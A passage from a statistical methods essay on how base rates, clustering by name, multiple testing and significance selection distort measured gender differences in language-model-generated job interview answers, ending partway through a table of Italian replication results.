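The *base rate* of a dimension, meaning how common its words are in the texts overall, strongly affects the score ratio. Suppose that men's answers contain one more word per thousand from some category than women's, a gap of 0.1 percentage points. Men then score 50% higher if the category makes up 0.2% of the words in women's answers, 10% higher if it makes up 1%, and only 0.7% higher if it makes up 15%, as pronouns might.

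The number of extra words is the same in all three cases. If the dimensions that favour men are mostly rare and those that favour women mostly common, the male-favouring differences will tend to look larger as ratios.

### From a standardised difference to a ratio

The percentage of pronouns varies much more from answer to answer than the percentage of words about risk, so it may seem unfair to treat a gap of one word per thousand as the same size in both. The standardised difference, d, allows for this by dividing the gap by the standard deviation. But even when two dimensions have the same d, the rarer one usually has the larger ratio.

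The reason takes three steps. Let s be the pooled standard deviation and A the average score across both groups.

1. By definition, d = (M − F)/s, so M − F = d × s.
2. When M and F are close, ln(M/F) ≈ (M − F)/A.
3. Putting these together, ln(M/F) ≈ d × (s/A).

The last term, s/A, is the coefficient of variation, so the log ratio is roughly d times that coefficient. The power words and pronouns in the previous section fit this well. Power words had a d of 0.15 and a coefficient of variation of about 1.5, which gives a log ratio of 0.22. Pronouns had a d of 0.25 but a coefficient of variation of only 0.28, which gives 0.07.

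Rare words have a high coefficient of variation because small counts are erratic. If each word in an answer has the same small, independent chance of belonging to a category, the count approximately follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance equals its mean. With an average count of m, the standard deviation is √m and the coefficient of variation is √m/m, or 1/√m. For 200-word answers and a d of 0.1, this gives:

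| Base rate | Average count | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Log ratio | Score ratio | Extra words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30 | 5.48 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 1.02 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.071 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 0.158 | 1.17 | 0.06 |

The log ratio is almost nine times as large for the rarest dimension as for the most common one, even though the gap is only one extra word in every 16 answers for the rarest dimension, compared with one in every two for the most common.

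Real text does not follow the Poisson distribution exactly. An applicant who mentions one risk will often mention another, so the counts vary more than the distribution implies. Counts of genetic fragments have the same problem, and *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* (Love, Huber and Anders, 2014) uses a variance of m + αm², where α measures the extra variation. Dividing by m² gives a squared coefficient of variation of 1/m + α. The 1/m term shrinks as words become more common, but α does not. With an α of 0.05 for every dimension, the log ratio at 0.2% would be about 5.5 times the one at 15%, compared with almost nine times under the Poisson distribution. Counts from a language model can also vary less than the Poisson distribution implies, for example if the model puts the same stock phrase in nearly every answer.

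Pustejovsky (2021), in *Implications of mean-variance relationships for standardized mean differences*, uses the same relationship to argue that d can also mislead, so none of this shows that d is the correct measure and the ratio a distorted one. He simulated 60 studies in which one group's average was always about 0.7 times the other's, while the baseline and the length of the test varied. The standardised differences varied widely, and those two features explained about 92% of the variation in their true sizes. A researcher who looked only at d might have concluded that the effect itself depended on those features.

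In a later talk, *What are we modeling?* (2025), Pustejovsky calls the choice of measure a modelling assumption and suggests testing each measure by how well it predicts a study left out of the analysis. In a review of nicotine replacement therapy that he uses as an example, ratios of quitting rates predicted the omitted studies much better than differences between the rates did. A researcher could run a similar test on interview answers by leaving out one job at a time.

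### Are the male-favouring dimensions rarer?

Word rarity could plausibly explain some of the difference in intensity in the 2024 interview study. The table groups the main dimensions named in Kong and colleagues' results by type of vocabulary. This grouping is only a rough guide to base rates, which were not measured.

| Type of dimension | Favoured men | Favoured women |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical words that appear in nearly every sentence | None named | Total, personal and impersonal pronouns; common verbs; adverbs |
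| Broad topics | None named | Social processes, social behaviour |
| Narrow topics | Risk, achievement, power, acquire, fulfil | Need, want, politeness, emotion |
| Not a percentage of words | Word count, words per sentence, analytical thinking | None named |

The grammatical dimensions are all female-favouring, and they are unlikely to have large ratios because the words they count are common. If pronouns make up 15% of all words for men, they would have to make up 22.5% for women to score 50% higher, which is 15 extra pronouns in a 200-word answer. On a dimension with a base rate of 0.2%, men would score 50% higher with only one extra word in every five answers.

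This could create an asymmetry even if every difference had the same d. Suppose d is 0.1 throughout, the five grammatical dimensions each have a base rate of 15%, and the nine narrow topics each have a base rate of 1%. Using the log ratios from the earlier table, the average intensity is 0.071 for the five narrow male-favouring dimensions and 0.042 for the nine female-favouring dimensions that are grammatical or narrow. The male-favouring differences therefore look 1.7 times as large.

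Some dimensions do not fit this explanation. If rarity is what matters, need, want and politeness should have large female-favouring ratios. Word count and words per sentence probably do not fit it either. Answers to the same question are often similar in length, which means a low coefficient of variation and a small ratio for a given d. Including these two dimensions would therefore tend to lower the male-favouring average. Analytical thinking is a percentile score, for which a ratio has no clear meaning.

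Rarity remains a hypothesis about the 2024 result until someone compares each dimension's ratio with its base rate in the job-interview answers themselves. Average scores for everyday English are not enough, because base rates depend on the type of text. Achievement words, for example, are probably much more common in job-interview answers than in novels or casual conversation.

With those figures, a researcher could plot intensity on the log-ratio scale against base rate, using logarithmic axes for both. The slope would help to show how gender affects the model's writing:

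- A flat line would mean that the model multiplies rare and common words by similar factors.
- A slope of about −½ would suggest similar standardised differences, if the counts are roughly Poisson. A dimension 100 times rarer would then have a log ratio 10 times as large.
- A slope of −1 would mean that the model adds a similar number of words whatever the category, so a dimension 100 times rarer would have a log ratio 100 times as large.

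If the male-favouring dimensions still had larger ratios than female-favouring ones with similar base rates, rarity could not be the whole explanation.

### When more of one word means less of another

Percentages of words also share one total, so adding words to one category can lower the percentages of others. Suppose a model writes the same 200-word answer for men and women but adds two achievement words to the men's version. The women's version has two achievement words and 30 pronouns in 200 words, while the men's has four achievement words and 30 pronouns in 202 words.

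Men now score 98% higher on achievement. The added words also make women score 1% higher on pronouns, at 15.00% against 14.85%, although both versions contain the same pronouns. For the same reason, women score 1% higher on every other percentage dimension that appears in the text and doesn't include the added words.

Most of these small differences would be hard to detect in rarely used categories. With 4,200 answers for each gender and roughly Poisson counts, a 1% difference would usually be significant for pronouns but rarely for a category with a base rate of 1%. A significance test would therefore tend to pick out common grammatical words.

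This closely resembles the pattern Kong and colleagues found, where the female-favouring differences were more numerous but smaller, and several involved grammatical words. Men's answers were also longer, as they would be if the model had added something to them. But extra words in men's answers can't easily explain why women scored higher on need, want and emotion. Conversely, adding pronouns to women's answers would slightly raise men's scores relative to women's on everything else.

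Counting the words in each category per answer, as well as calculating percentages, is an easy way to check for this problem. If women's answers have a higher percentage of pronouns but no more pronouns per answer, the percentage is higher because the rest of the text is shorter. The ratio of one category to another, such as achievement words per pronoun, avoids the problem because the total word count cancels out.

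### Counting the same difference several times

Many LIWC dimensions contain others. In Kong and colleagues' list, personal pronouns are part of total pronouns, which are part of total function words, which are part of an overall linguistic dimension.

Suppose that women's 200-word answers have 21 personal pronouns and men's have 20, and that the extra one replaces a noun. If men's answers also have 30 pronouns in total, 110 function words and 140 words in the linguistic dimension, the single extra word has these effects:

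| Dimension | Men's count | Women's count | Women score higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 20 | 21 | 5.0% |
| Total pronouns | 30 | 31 | 3.3% |
| Total function words | 110 | 111 | 0.9% |
| Linguistic | 140 | 141 | 0.7% |

A researcher who treats these nested dimensions as separate will count four female-favouring differences with an average size of 2.5%, instead of one difference twice that size.

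Nesting also affects men's scores, since an extra achievement word raises the broader drives dimension too. But that chain has only two levels on Kong and colleagues' list, so it dilutes the average less. If the longer chains tend to favour women, nesting will make the female-favouring differences look more numerous and smaller.

One solution is to keep only the narrowest dimensions. Another is to average within each family of related dimensions before averaging across families, so that pronouns and function words together count once. Neither method removes partial overlaps, such as words that count towards both achievement and positive emotion.

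### Large ratios that come from chance

Even if a model treated men and women identically, a limited sample of answers would show some differences. Intensity ignores direction, so these chance differences do not cancel out when averaged. With 2,000 answers of 200 words for each gender and word counts that follow a Poisson distribution, chance alone would produce an average intensity of about 0.04 on the log scale for a dimension with a base rate of 0.2%, and about 0.005 for a dimension with a base rate of 15%. With 200 answers for each gender, both figures would be about three times as large.

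Dropping words below a minimum frequency often just moves the problem to words just above the cutoff. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) discusses a published list of the baby names that best indicate highly educated parents. The list included only names that appeared at least ten times, and Monroe and colleagues suspect that many of the top names barely met that minimum.

Their example compares how Democratic and Republican senators spoke about abortion in 1999 and 2000. Ranking words by the difference in percentages put common words such as "to" and "the" near the top, while ranking them by ratio put obscure words there. For example, the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

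### Adding words from background text

Monroe and colleagues' solution has two parts. The first is an *informative prior*, which works as though each group had also used some imaginary words with the same frequencies as a background text. In a comparison of men's and women's answers, let y be the number of times a word appears in one group's answers and n the total number of words in them. If the researcher adds a₀ imaginary words, of which a are the word in question, the difference between the groups in log-odds is

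δ = ln[(y_M + a)/(n_M + a₀ − y_M − a)] − ln[(y_F + a)/(n_F + a₀ − y_F − a)].

A word's odds are the number of times it appears divided by the number of other words. These odds are close to the word's share of the text, so δ is close to a log ratio.

The second part divides δ by its standard error to give a z-score. For most words, the variance of δ is approximately

1/(y_M + a) + 1/(y_F + a).

The z-score greatly reduces the influence of rare words. For example, if each group's answers contain 100,000 words and we ignore the prior, a word that appears six times for men and twice for women has a log-odds difference of 1.10 and a z-score of 1.3. A word that appears 3,300 times for men and 3,000 times for women has a smaller difference, 0.10, but a larger z-score, 3.9.

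The prior mainly reduces differences in words that are no more common in these texts than elsewhere. Suppose "teamwork" and "however" each appear 60 times in men's answers and 40 times in women's, so δ is 0.41 for both. The researcher then adds 100,000 imaginary words to each group, including two uses of "teamwork" and 50 of "however". The difference falls only to 0.39 for "teamwork" but to 0.20 for "however". In the Senate speeches, adding a prior based on speeches about many topics replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the 20 most Republican words with words such as "infant" and "brutal".

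For generated answers, this method would be most useful for finding which words cause a difference in a dimension, such as men's higher score for achievement in Kong and colleagues' study. But the z-score grows with the number of answers collected, even if the model's behaviour stays the same, so it does not measure intensity.

### Shrinking uncertain ratios

Love and colleagues instead keep the log ratio but *shrink* it towards zero when the evidence is weak. Their program, DESeq2, compares the activity of thousands of genes between two groups of samples. Without this correction, the least active genes seem to differ most between the groups, because their counts are so low.

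DESeq2 first calculates an ordinary log ratio for every gene. It then fits a bell curve centred on zero to all these ratios and uses the curve as a prior, which represents how large differences usually are. If the curve has a standard deviation of σ and the error in a ratio is roughly normal, the result is approximately

shrunken log ratio = raw log ratio × σ²/(σ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the raw log ratio. Suppose that σ is 0.1 and there are 200 answers for each gender, each 200 words long. With Poisson counts, a dimension with a base rate of 0.2% would keep only 29% of its raw log ratio, while one at 15% would keep 97%. With 2,000 answers for each gender, they would keep 80% and almost 100%.

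Love and colleagues tested this by splitting data from two strains of mice into halves. Of the 100 genes with the largest raw ratios in one half, 21 were also in the top 100 in the other half, compared with 81 after shrinkage. They argue that adding a fixed number to every count works less well because it accounts for low counts but not for sample size or how much a particular gene varies.

How well shrinkage works depends on the prior. If many genes really differ, the fitted prior is wide and shrinks the ratios very little, as *aFold* points out. A prior centred on zero can also hide real differences. People with Down syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21, which raises the activity of its genes. *Transcription dosage compensation does not occur in Down syndrome* reports that shrinkage makes more of these genes look as though the body has compensated for the extra copy.

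The same could happen to a real gender difference in words about risk. A study with 51 overlapping dimensions also has much less information for estimating σ than one with thousands of genes, so it should report the raw ratios alongside the shrunken ones.

Shrinkage only corrects for chance. As the number of answers grows, the shrunken ratios approach the raw ones, so a dimension with a base rate of 0.2% and a d of 0.1 will still have a score ratio of about 1.17. Comparing dimensions with similar base rates, or reporting the number of extra words per answer, deals better with the effect of a low base rate.

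## What a significance test adds, and what selecting on it distorts

A score ratio does not show how easily chance could have produced it. Shrinkage deals with this by reducing uncertain ratios. Most studies of generated text instead run a significance test on each dimension and focus on the differences that pass. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if gender had no effect on the scores. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below .05.

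### How the Mann-Whitney test works

Both interview studies used the Mann-Whitney U test, which works on ranks. Suppose that four men's answers contain 0, 2, 3 and 15 power words, and that four women's answers of the same length contain 1, 4, 5 and 6. The first step is to put all eight in order:

| Power words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Man | Woman | Man | Man | Woman | Woman | Woman | Man |
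| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The men's ranks add up to 1 + 3 + 4 + 8 = 16. The lowest total that four answers could have is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and U is the difference between the two, which is 6. In general, if a group has n answers and its ranks add up to R, then

U = R − n(n + 1)/2.

U is also the number of man-woman pairs in which the man's answer scores higher, with ties counting as half. There are 16 pairs here. The man's answer with 2 power words scores higher than one woman's answer, the one with 3 also scores higher than one, and the one with 15 scores higher than all four, so U is 6.

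Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random man's answer scores higher than a random woman's. Here it is 6/16, or 37.5%. If gender had no effect, it would be 50%.

The p-value is the share of all possible divisions of the eight ranks into two groups of four that give a U at least as far from 8 (half the pairs) as this one. There are 70 divisions, all equally likely if gender has no effect, and 48 of them meet this condition, so the p-value is 48/70, or .69. Very small samples can never produce a significant result, and *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* puts the limit at seven observations in total. With four men and three women, for example, there are only 35 possible divisions, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of 2/35, or .057.

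Some sources calculate U the other way round. The formula in *Intraday Seasonalities and Nonstationarity of Trading Volume in Financial Markets* would give 10 for the men's ranks, which is the number of pairs the women win. Converting a published U into a probability of superiority therefore requires knowing which group's wins it counts.

The *rank-biserial correlation* is the probability of superiority rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) report it for their main comparisons in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They asked six models to rate how well jobs suited candidates, from 1 to 10. For female candidates, the average rating was 7.53 when the job advert used communal language and 6.72 when it used agentic language. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.309, which means that a random communal advert had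 about a 65% chance of getting a higher rating than a random agentic one.

### Ranks and averages can disagree

In the example with eight answers, men average 5 power words and women average 4. The score ratio is 1.25 in men's favour, but a random woman's answer has a 62.5% chance of containing more power words than a random man's. One extreme answer raises the men's average a lot. The test uses only that answer's rank, which is the highest, so the result would be the same whether it had 7 power words or 70.

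Memon's English results include some striking disagreements between the size of a difference and its p-value:

| Dimension | Score ratio | Standardised difference (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 1.155 | +0.016 | .192 |
| Aggression | 1.043 | +0.035 | .004 |
| Travelling | 1.045 | +0.022 | .380 |
| Party | 0.949 | −0.021 | .001 |

Confusion has the largest ratio of all 20 dimensions, in either direction, but it is not significant. Travelling and party have standardised differences of almost the same size in opposite directions, but only party is significant. A t-test, which compares averages, would give p-values of about .06 and .07 for these two, so neither would be significant.

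Rare words can easily produce a large ratio without a significant result. Suppose that 2.3% of men's answers and 2.0% of women's contain one word about confusion and the rest contain none. Men's average is then 15% higher, but about 96% of man-woman pairs are tied, and the probability of superiority is only 50.15%. Even with 14,705 equally long answers for each gender, as in Memon's experiment, the p-value would be about .08.

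A test can also be significant when the groups have the same mean and the same median. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, simulated pairs of such groups with standard deviations that differed by 10%. The data were skewed, with many low values and a few high ones, as scores for rare words usually are. With 1,000 observations in each group, the Mann-Whitney test was significant 99% of the time for one type of skewed distribution and 28% of the time for another. The t-test was significant about 5% of the time for both, as it should be when the means are equal.

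The Mann-Whitney test correctly detected a probability of superiority above 50%, since the true value was 56% in the first case and 52% in the second. But many researchers use the test to compare averages or medians. Kong and colleagues write that they used it "to compare the average LIWC scores". For large studies of averages, Fagerland recommends a version of the t-test that allows for unequal spreads. In a study of score ratios, the 95% interval for the log ratio serves the same purpose, since it shows whether the data are compatible with a ratio of 1.

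A difference in spread can also cause false positives. In simulations with bell-shaped data, *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* found that the test rejected too often when the two groups were the same size but had different spreads, even though neither group tended to score higher. The Brunner-Munzel test, a modified version, allows for unequal spreads but rejects too often in small samples.

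### More text makes smaller differences significant

In a medical trial, recruiting more patients is slow and expensive. A researcher studying a language model can simply generate more answers, and the size of difference that counts as significant shrinks accordingly. With n answers for each gender, the smallest significant d is about 1.96 × √(2/n), if the answers are independent. If the scores also follow a bell curve, each d corresponds to a particular probability of superiority:

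| Answers per gender | Smallest significant d | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 350 | 0.15 | 54% |
| 4,200 | 0.043 | 51.2% |
| 14,705 | 0.023 | 50.6% |

With 50 answers for each gender, only a fairly large difference can be significant, but with 14,705, a difference can be significant even when a random man's answer outscores a random woman's 50.6% of the time, very close to the 50% expected by chance.

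Memon's result for aggression was a d of 0.035. On a t-test, the same d would have a p-value of .86 with 50 answers for each gender and .43 with 1,000. It would become significant with about 6,300.

Changing the name in a prompt changes the model's probabilities for the next word at least slightly, so a true difference of exactly zero is unlikely on most dimensions. With enough text, the differences on nearly all dimensions would become significant. The number of significant dimensions therefore depends partly on how much text the researcher generated, and can be compared between studies or models only if the amounts of text are similar.

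### Answers that share a name

The figures above treat every answer as independent, but Memon's 14,705 answers for each gender came from only 50 names, about 294 per name. With enough text, the peculiarities of a few names could produce a significant "gender" difference.

The usual claim is about how a model writes for men and women in general, not for 100 particular names. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a language model test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The same reasoning applies to names. A new sample would give a somewhat different result, and the p-value should allow for that.

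The *design effect* shows how much this matters. As *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, explains, it is

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per name and ρ is the correlation between answers that share a name. The variance of the average is larger by this factor than it would be for independent answers. For Memon's experiment, different values of ρ would have these consequences:

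| Correlation within a name (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers per gender | Smallest significant d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14,705 | 0.023 |
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 11,400 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 3,700 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 15.7 | 940 | 0.090 |

There are so many answers per name that a correlation (ρ) of only about 0.004 would be enough to raise the p-value for aggression above .05. Memon has published her answers, so anyone could estimate the real ρ.

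Miller calculated the effect of this kind of grouping on real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correct standard error was only 10% larger.

Generating more answers for the same names helps only up to a point, and adding names is more effective. If ρ is 0.01, 50 names can never provide more information than 5,000 independent answers (50 divided by 0.01), however many answers the model writes.

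There are several ways to allow for repeated names:

- Average the answers for each name, then compare the 50 men's averages with the 50 women's. This is the simplest method.
- Keep the individual answers but use *clustered standard errors*, which add the correlations within each name to the usual formula.
- Fit a *mixed model*, which treats each score as the sum of a gender effect, an effect for the particular name, effects for the job and the question, and random noise.

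Jobs need different treatment from names because every job appears with both genders, whereas each name belongs to only one. Calculating the gender gap separately for each job removes anything that affects both genders equally, which makes the comparison more precise. It also shows whether the gap varies between jobs. If the gap varies, a claim about jobs in general should rest on how consistent the 60 gaps are, not on the total number of answers.

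A claim about interview questions in general would be much harder to support, because both studies used only five. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal 5% error rate give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. For small tests with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

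### Testing many dimensions at once

If a model wrote identically for men and women, each test would still have a 5% chance of a significant result. Twenty independent tests would produce one false positive on average, with a 64% chance of at least one. Memon ran 20 tests on her English answers, found five significant differences and did not correct for the number of tests.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value must be at or below .0025 (.05/20) to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positives across the 20 tests to at most 5%.

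The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, again to 5%. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with its rank × .05/20. The procedure then accepts the last result that meets its threshold, along with everything ranked above it. These are Memon's six smallest p-values:

| Rank | Dimension | Higher score | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
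|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Affection | Women | < .001 | .0025 | .0025 |
| 2 | Friends | Women | < .001 | .0025 | .0050 |
| 3 | Party | Women | .001 | .0025 | .0075 |
| 4 | Aggression | Men | .004 | .0025 | .0100 |
| 5 | Sympathy | Women | .010 | .0025 | .0125 |
| 6 | Strength | Men | .122 | .0025 | .0150 |

All five significant differences remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but only the first three do after a Bonferroni correction, and all three favour women. A researcher comparing the intensity of significant differences after Bonferroni would therefore have no male-favouring ones to compare. Neither correction accounts for repeated names, which could weaken all five results.

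Researchers also have to decide which tests to count together. Kitahara and Yamaguchi corrected within each of their experiments but not across them, because each experiment addressed a different question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects across every comparison it runs, so users can't correct for only the few they want to report. When a single claim is based on many tests, it makes sense to count them all. The claim about intensity in the 2024 interview study drew on up to 765 tests, for which the Bonferroni threshold would be about .00007.

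The number of tests matters most when researchers divide their data finely. Memon also tested all 20 dimensions within each of the 60 jobs, 1,200 tests in all. From her percentages, about 66 (5.5%) appear to have been significant, and chance alone would produce about 60. She describes gender bias as almost seven times as common in retail and service jobs as in education and training. But each category contains only three jobs, so she is comparing 7 significant results out of 60 with 1 out of 60, when chance would produce about 3 in each.

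This does not show that the model treats men and women alike within each job. With only about 245 answers per gender for each job, a difference would need a d of about 0.18 to be significant. The largest d in her English results as a whole was 0.047.

### Why selected differences look too large

Averaging only the differences that pass a significance test can make a study of intensity worse. Suppose two dimensions have the same true log ratio, 0.05, so one gender scores about 5% higher on each. One consists of common words and has a coefficient of variation of 0.3, while the other consists of rare words and has a coefficient of variation of 2. Each gender has 4,200 independent answers, the number the 2024 study would have for one model and one question if it used 70 names per gender.

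If both genders have the same coefficient of variation, the standard error of the log ratio is that coefficient × √(2/4,200):

- For the common words, it is 0.0065. A log ratio is significant if it is larger than 1.96 times this, or about 0.013. The true value is far above the cutoff, so the difference is nearly always significant and the estimates cluster around 0.05.
- For the rare words, it is 0.044, and the cutoff is about 0.086. A correct estimate of 0.05 would not be significant. The difference passes only when chance has made it look at least 1.7 times as large as it really is.

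The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a difference of a given size. The next table shows how power and exaggeration change with the coefficient of variation, when the true log ratio is always 0.05:

| Coefficient of variation | Smallest significant log ratio | Power | Average size when significant | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.013 | Almost 100% | 0.050 | 1.0 times |
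| 1 | 0.043 | 63% | 0.063 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 0.086 | 21% | 0.110 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 0.128 | 12% | 0.160 | 3.2 times |

Suppose a model has ten male-favouring dimensions with a coefficient of variation of 2 and ten female-favouring dimensions with a coefficient of 0.3. The true log ratio is 0.05 in size on all 20. After selecting on significance, the researcher would typically have two male-favouring differences with an average size of 0.11 and ten female-favouring differences with an average size of 0.05. The male-favouring differences would appear fewer but more than twice as large, although the two sides are equally intense.

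Kong and colleagues reported this same combination and averaged only the significant differences, so selection could have contributed to their result. How much it contributed depends on the coefficients of variation and the true ratios, neither of which they report. The cutoffs would also be less sharp in their study, because selection with the Mann-Whitney test depends on ranks and not directly on the log ratio.

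Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a *Type M* (magnitude) *error*. Their *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true size. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration starts to become a problem when power falls below about 50%.

Their main example is a study of 2,972 people that reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference of more than about 6.5 points could be significant. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that the true difference was well under 1 point. If it was 0.3 points, a significant estimate would be 25 times too large on average and would have about a 40% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

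Statisticians disagree about how useful these concepts are. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that there are better ways to teach the problem, such as calculating the smallest effect that could be significant in a given study, like the cutoff of 0.086 above. In a reply published with the post, Gelman still recommends using Type M errors regularly, but says he seldom needs them in his own applied work because he rarely selects on significance. Both accept that selecting on significance inflates effect sizes.

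Correcting for multiple tests raises the cutoff, so a significant result is better evidence that a difference exists but exaggerates its size more. With a Bonferroni correction for 51 dimensions, the rare words would need a log ratio of at least 0.144 to be significant, almost three times the true value.

### Why noise has a positive intensity

Reporting every dimension removes the selection, but chance differences still add to the average because intensity ignores their direction. If there is no true difference and the errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute difference is about 0.8 times the standard error. With 4,200 answers for each gender, this gives an intensity of 0.035 for dimensions with a coefficient of variation of 2, and 0.005 for those with a coefficient of 0.3. If the noisier dimensions happened to be mostly male-favouring, a model with no gender differences would seem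 to have an intensity asymmetry. Selecting only the significant results would raise the two intensities to about 0.10 and 0.015.

The bias is much smaller when there is a real difference. For the rare words with a true log ratio of 0.05, the average absolute value is about 0.055 across all experiments, compared with 0.110 across the experiments with significant results.

A significance test on an average can miss real differences that go in opposite directions. In *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) gave four models questions that people had posted online about education, jobs, investment and health, in versions for men and women. They found no significant gender difference in the amount of information in the answers for any category as a whole. Most individual questions did show substantial differences, but these often cancelled out within a category.

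This could mean that the models favour men on some questions and women on others, but answers to the same prompt also vary, especially at the temperature of 1 that Prabhune and colleagues used. For a subset of questions, they therefore collected 50 answers to each version and used t-tests to check whether the gender gap was larger than the variation between repeated answers.

### How to measure size without the distortion

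The easiest remedy is to report the log ratio and its 95% interval for every dimension, whether or not the difference is significant. Readers can then see which large differences are uncertain. Any average should include all the dimensions the researcher chose in advance.

A researcher who wants to focus on dimensions with good evidence of a difference can split the data, using one half to select the dimensions and decide which gender each one favours, and the other half to measure the size of each difference. Chance may have inflated a difference in the first half, but it is equally likely to raise or lower that difference in the second. For the rare words above, the second half would give the correct log ratio of 0.05 on average.

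The researcher should split the names, not the individual answers, because otherwise an unusual name could distort both halves in the same way. They should also keep each dimension's direction from the first half. If a dimension looked male-favouring there but women score higher in the second half, its log ratio should enter the male-favouring average as a negative number. Noise can then cancel out, which it could not do if the researcher took absolute values again.

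Third, splitting reduces power. With 2,100 answers for each gender in the first half, the chance of detecting the rare-word difference falls from 21% to 13%. With a language model, though, the researcher can avoid this loss by using all the existing answers to select dimensions, then measuring those dimensions on a new batch of answers generated with new names.

Splitting gives an unbiased estimate for the selected dimensions, but those dimensions may not be typical of the rest. Among noisy dimensions, those with large true differences are the most likely to pass the test. An average over the selected dimensions can therefore show how large the detectable differences are, but not how large differences are across all dimensions.

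A researcher who wants to include every dimension and ignore direction can average squared log ratios. On average, the square of an estimated log ratio equals the square of the true log ratio plus the square of the standard error. For the rare words, this sum is 0.0025 + 0.0019 = 0.0044. Subtracting the squared standard error from each dimension's squared log ratio and averaging the results removes the contribution of noise, provided the standard errors account for repeated names. The result for a single dimension can be negative, so this works only for averages over many dimensions.

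## A replication in English and Italian, measured several ways

The 2024 interview study gave no figures for the size of its differences, so readers can't recalculate the asymmetry on another scale. Memon's thesis gives both averages, the score ratio, d and the p-value for every dimension, separately for English and Italian. She does not compare the intensity of the male-favouring and female-favouring sides, but readers can do so from her tables.

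### How the design differs from the original

| | Original (2024) | Replication (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet | DeepSeek |
| Language | English | English and Italian |
| Dictionary | LIWC | Empath |
| Dimensions | 51, of which 21 have a stereotype label | 20, all with a label (12 agentic, 8 communal) |
| Names | "70 most popular" | 50 men's and 50 women's in each language |
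| Gender cues | Name and pronoun | Name in English; name and many job titles in Italian |
| Answers | Not reported | 29,411 in each language |

The 60 jobs, the temperature and the topics of the five questions are essentially the same. The choice of dimensions probably matters most for intensity. All 20 of Memon's dimensions are topics such as money or friends, and none is grammatical. In the original study, very common words such as pronouns and verbs may have lowered the average ratio on the women's side, which can't happen here.

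It is hard to tell which model Memon tested, because she used "deepseek-chat", a name that DeepSeek has assigned to a series of different models. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name referred to V3-0324 on 29 May 2025, the date on the one raw answer Memon prints. DeepSeek switched it to V3.1 that August and to several later models after that. Memon gives no date for the Italian answers. If she collected them after the August switch, any difference between the English and Italian results could be due to the change of model rather than the language.

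It is also unclear whether only the name indicated gender in the English prompts, as Memon states. She may have used the original study's prompt, which included a pronoun in the same sentence as a request for JSON (a data format). The printed answer ends with leftover JSON, although that request isn't in the thesis's prompt template, and the recorded question follows the original study's wording rather than Memon's own list. Her published code should settle this.

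### English: small differences, mostly on the women's side

DeepSeek's English answers for men and women were very similar. Of the five significant differences, only aggression favoured men, with a score ratio of 104.3%. Affection, party, friends and sympathy favoured women, with ratios between 90.4% and 94.9%. After a Bonferroni correction, only female-favouring differences would remain significant. Confusion had a larger ratio, 115.5%, but the difference was not significant and the averages were only 0.020 and 0.017.

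Only one dimension, aggression, significantly favours men, so there is no real male-favouring average to compare. Aggression has a log ratio of 0.042, against an average of 0.076 for the four female-favouring dimensions. The standardised differences are practically equal (0.035 and 0.036), and the raw difference is slightly larger for aggression (0.026 against 0.024).

With the non-significant dimensions included, 12 dimensions favour men, seven favour women and independence is tied. The dimensions that favour women then have the higher intensity, both on the log scale (0.055 against 0.038) and in d (0.024 against 0.014). These numbers are tiny, and if gender had no effect, chance would still produce an average d of about 0.009 with this many independent answers.

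### Italian: larger differences on both sides

In Italian, 13 dimensions differed significantly, seven favouring men and six favouring women:

| Dimension | Men | Women | Score ratio | Log ratio | Raw difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.074 | 0.056 | 131.0% | +0.270 | +0.018 | +0.066 |
| Confusion | 0.090 | 0.072 | 125.3% | +0.226 | +0.018 | +0.067 |
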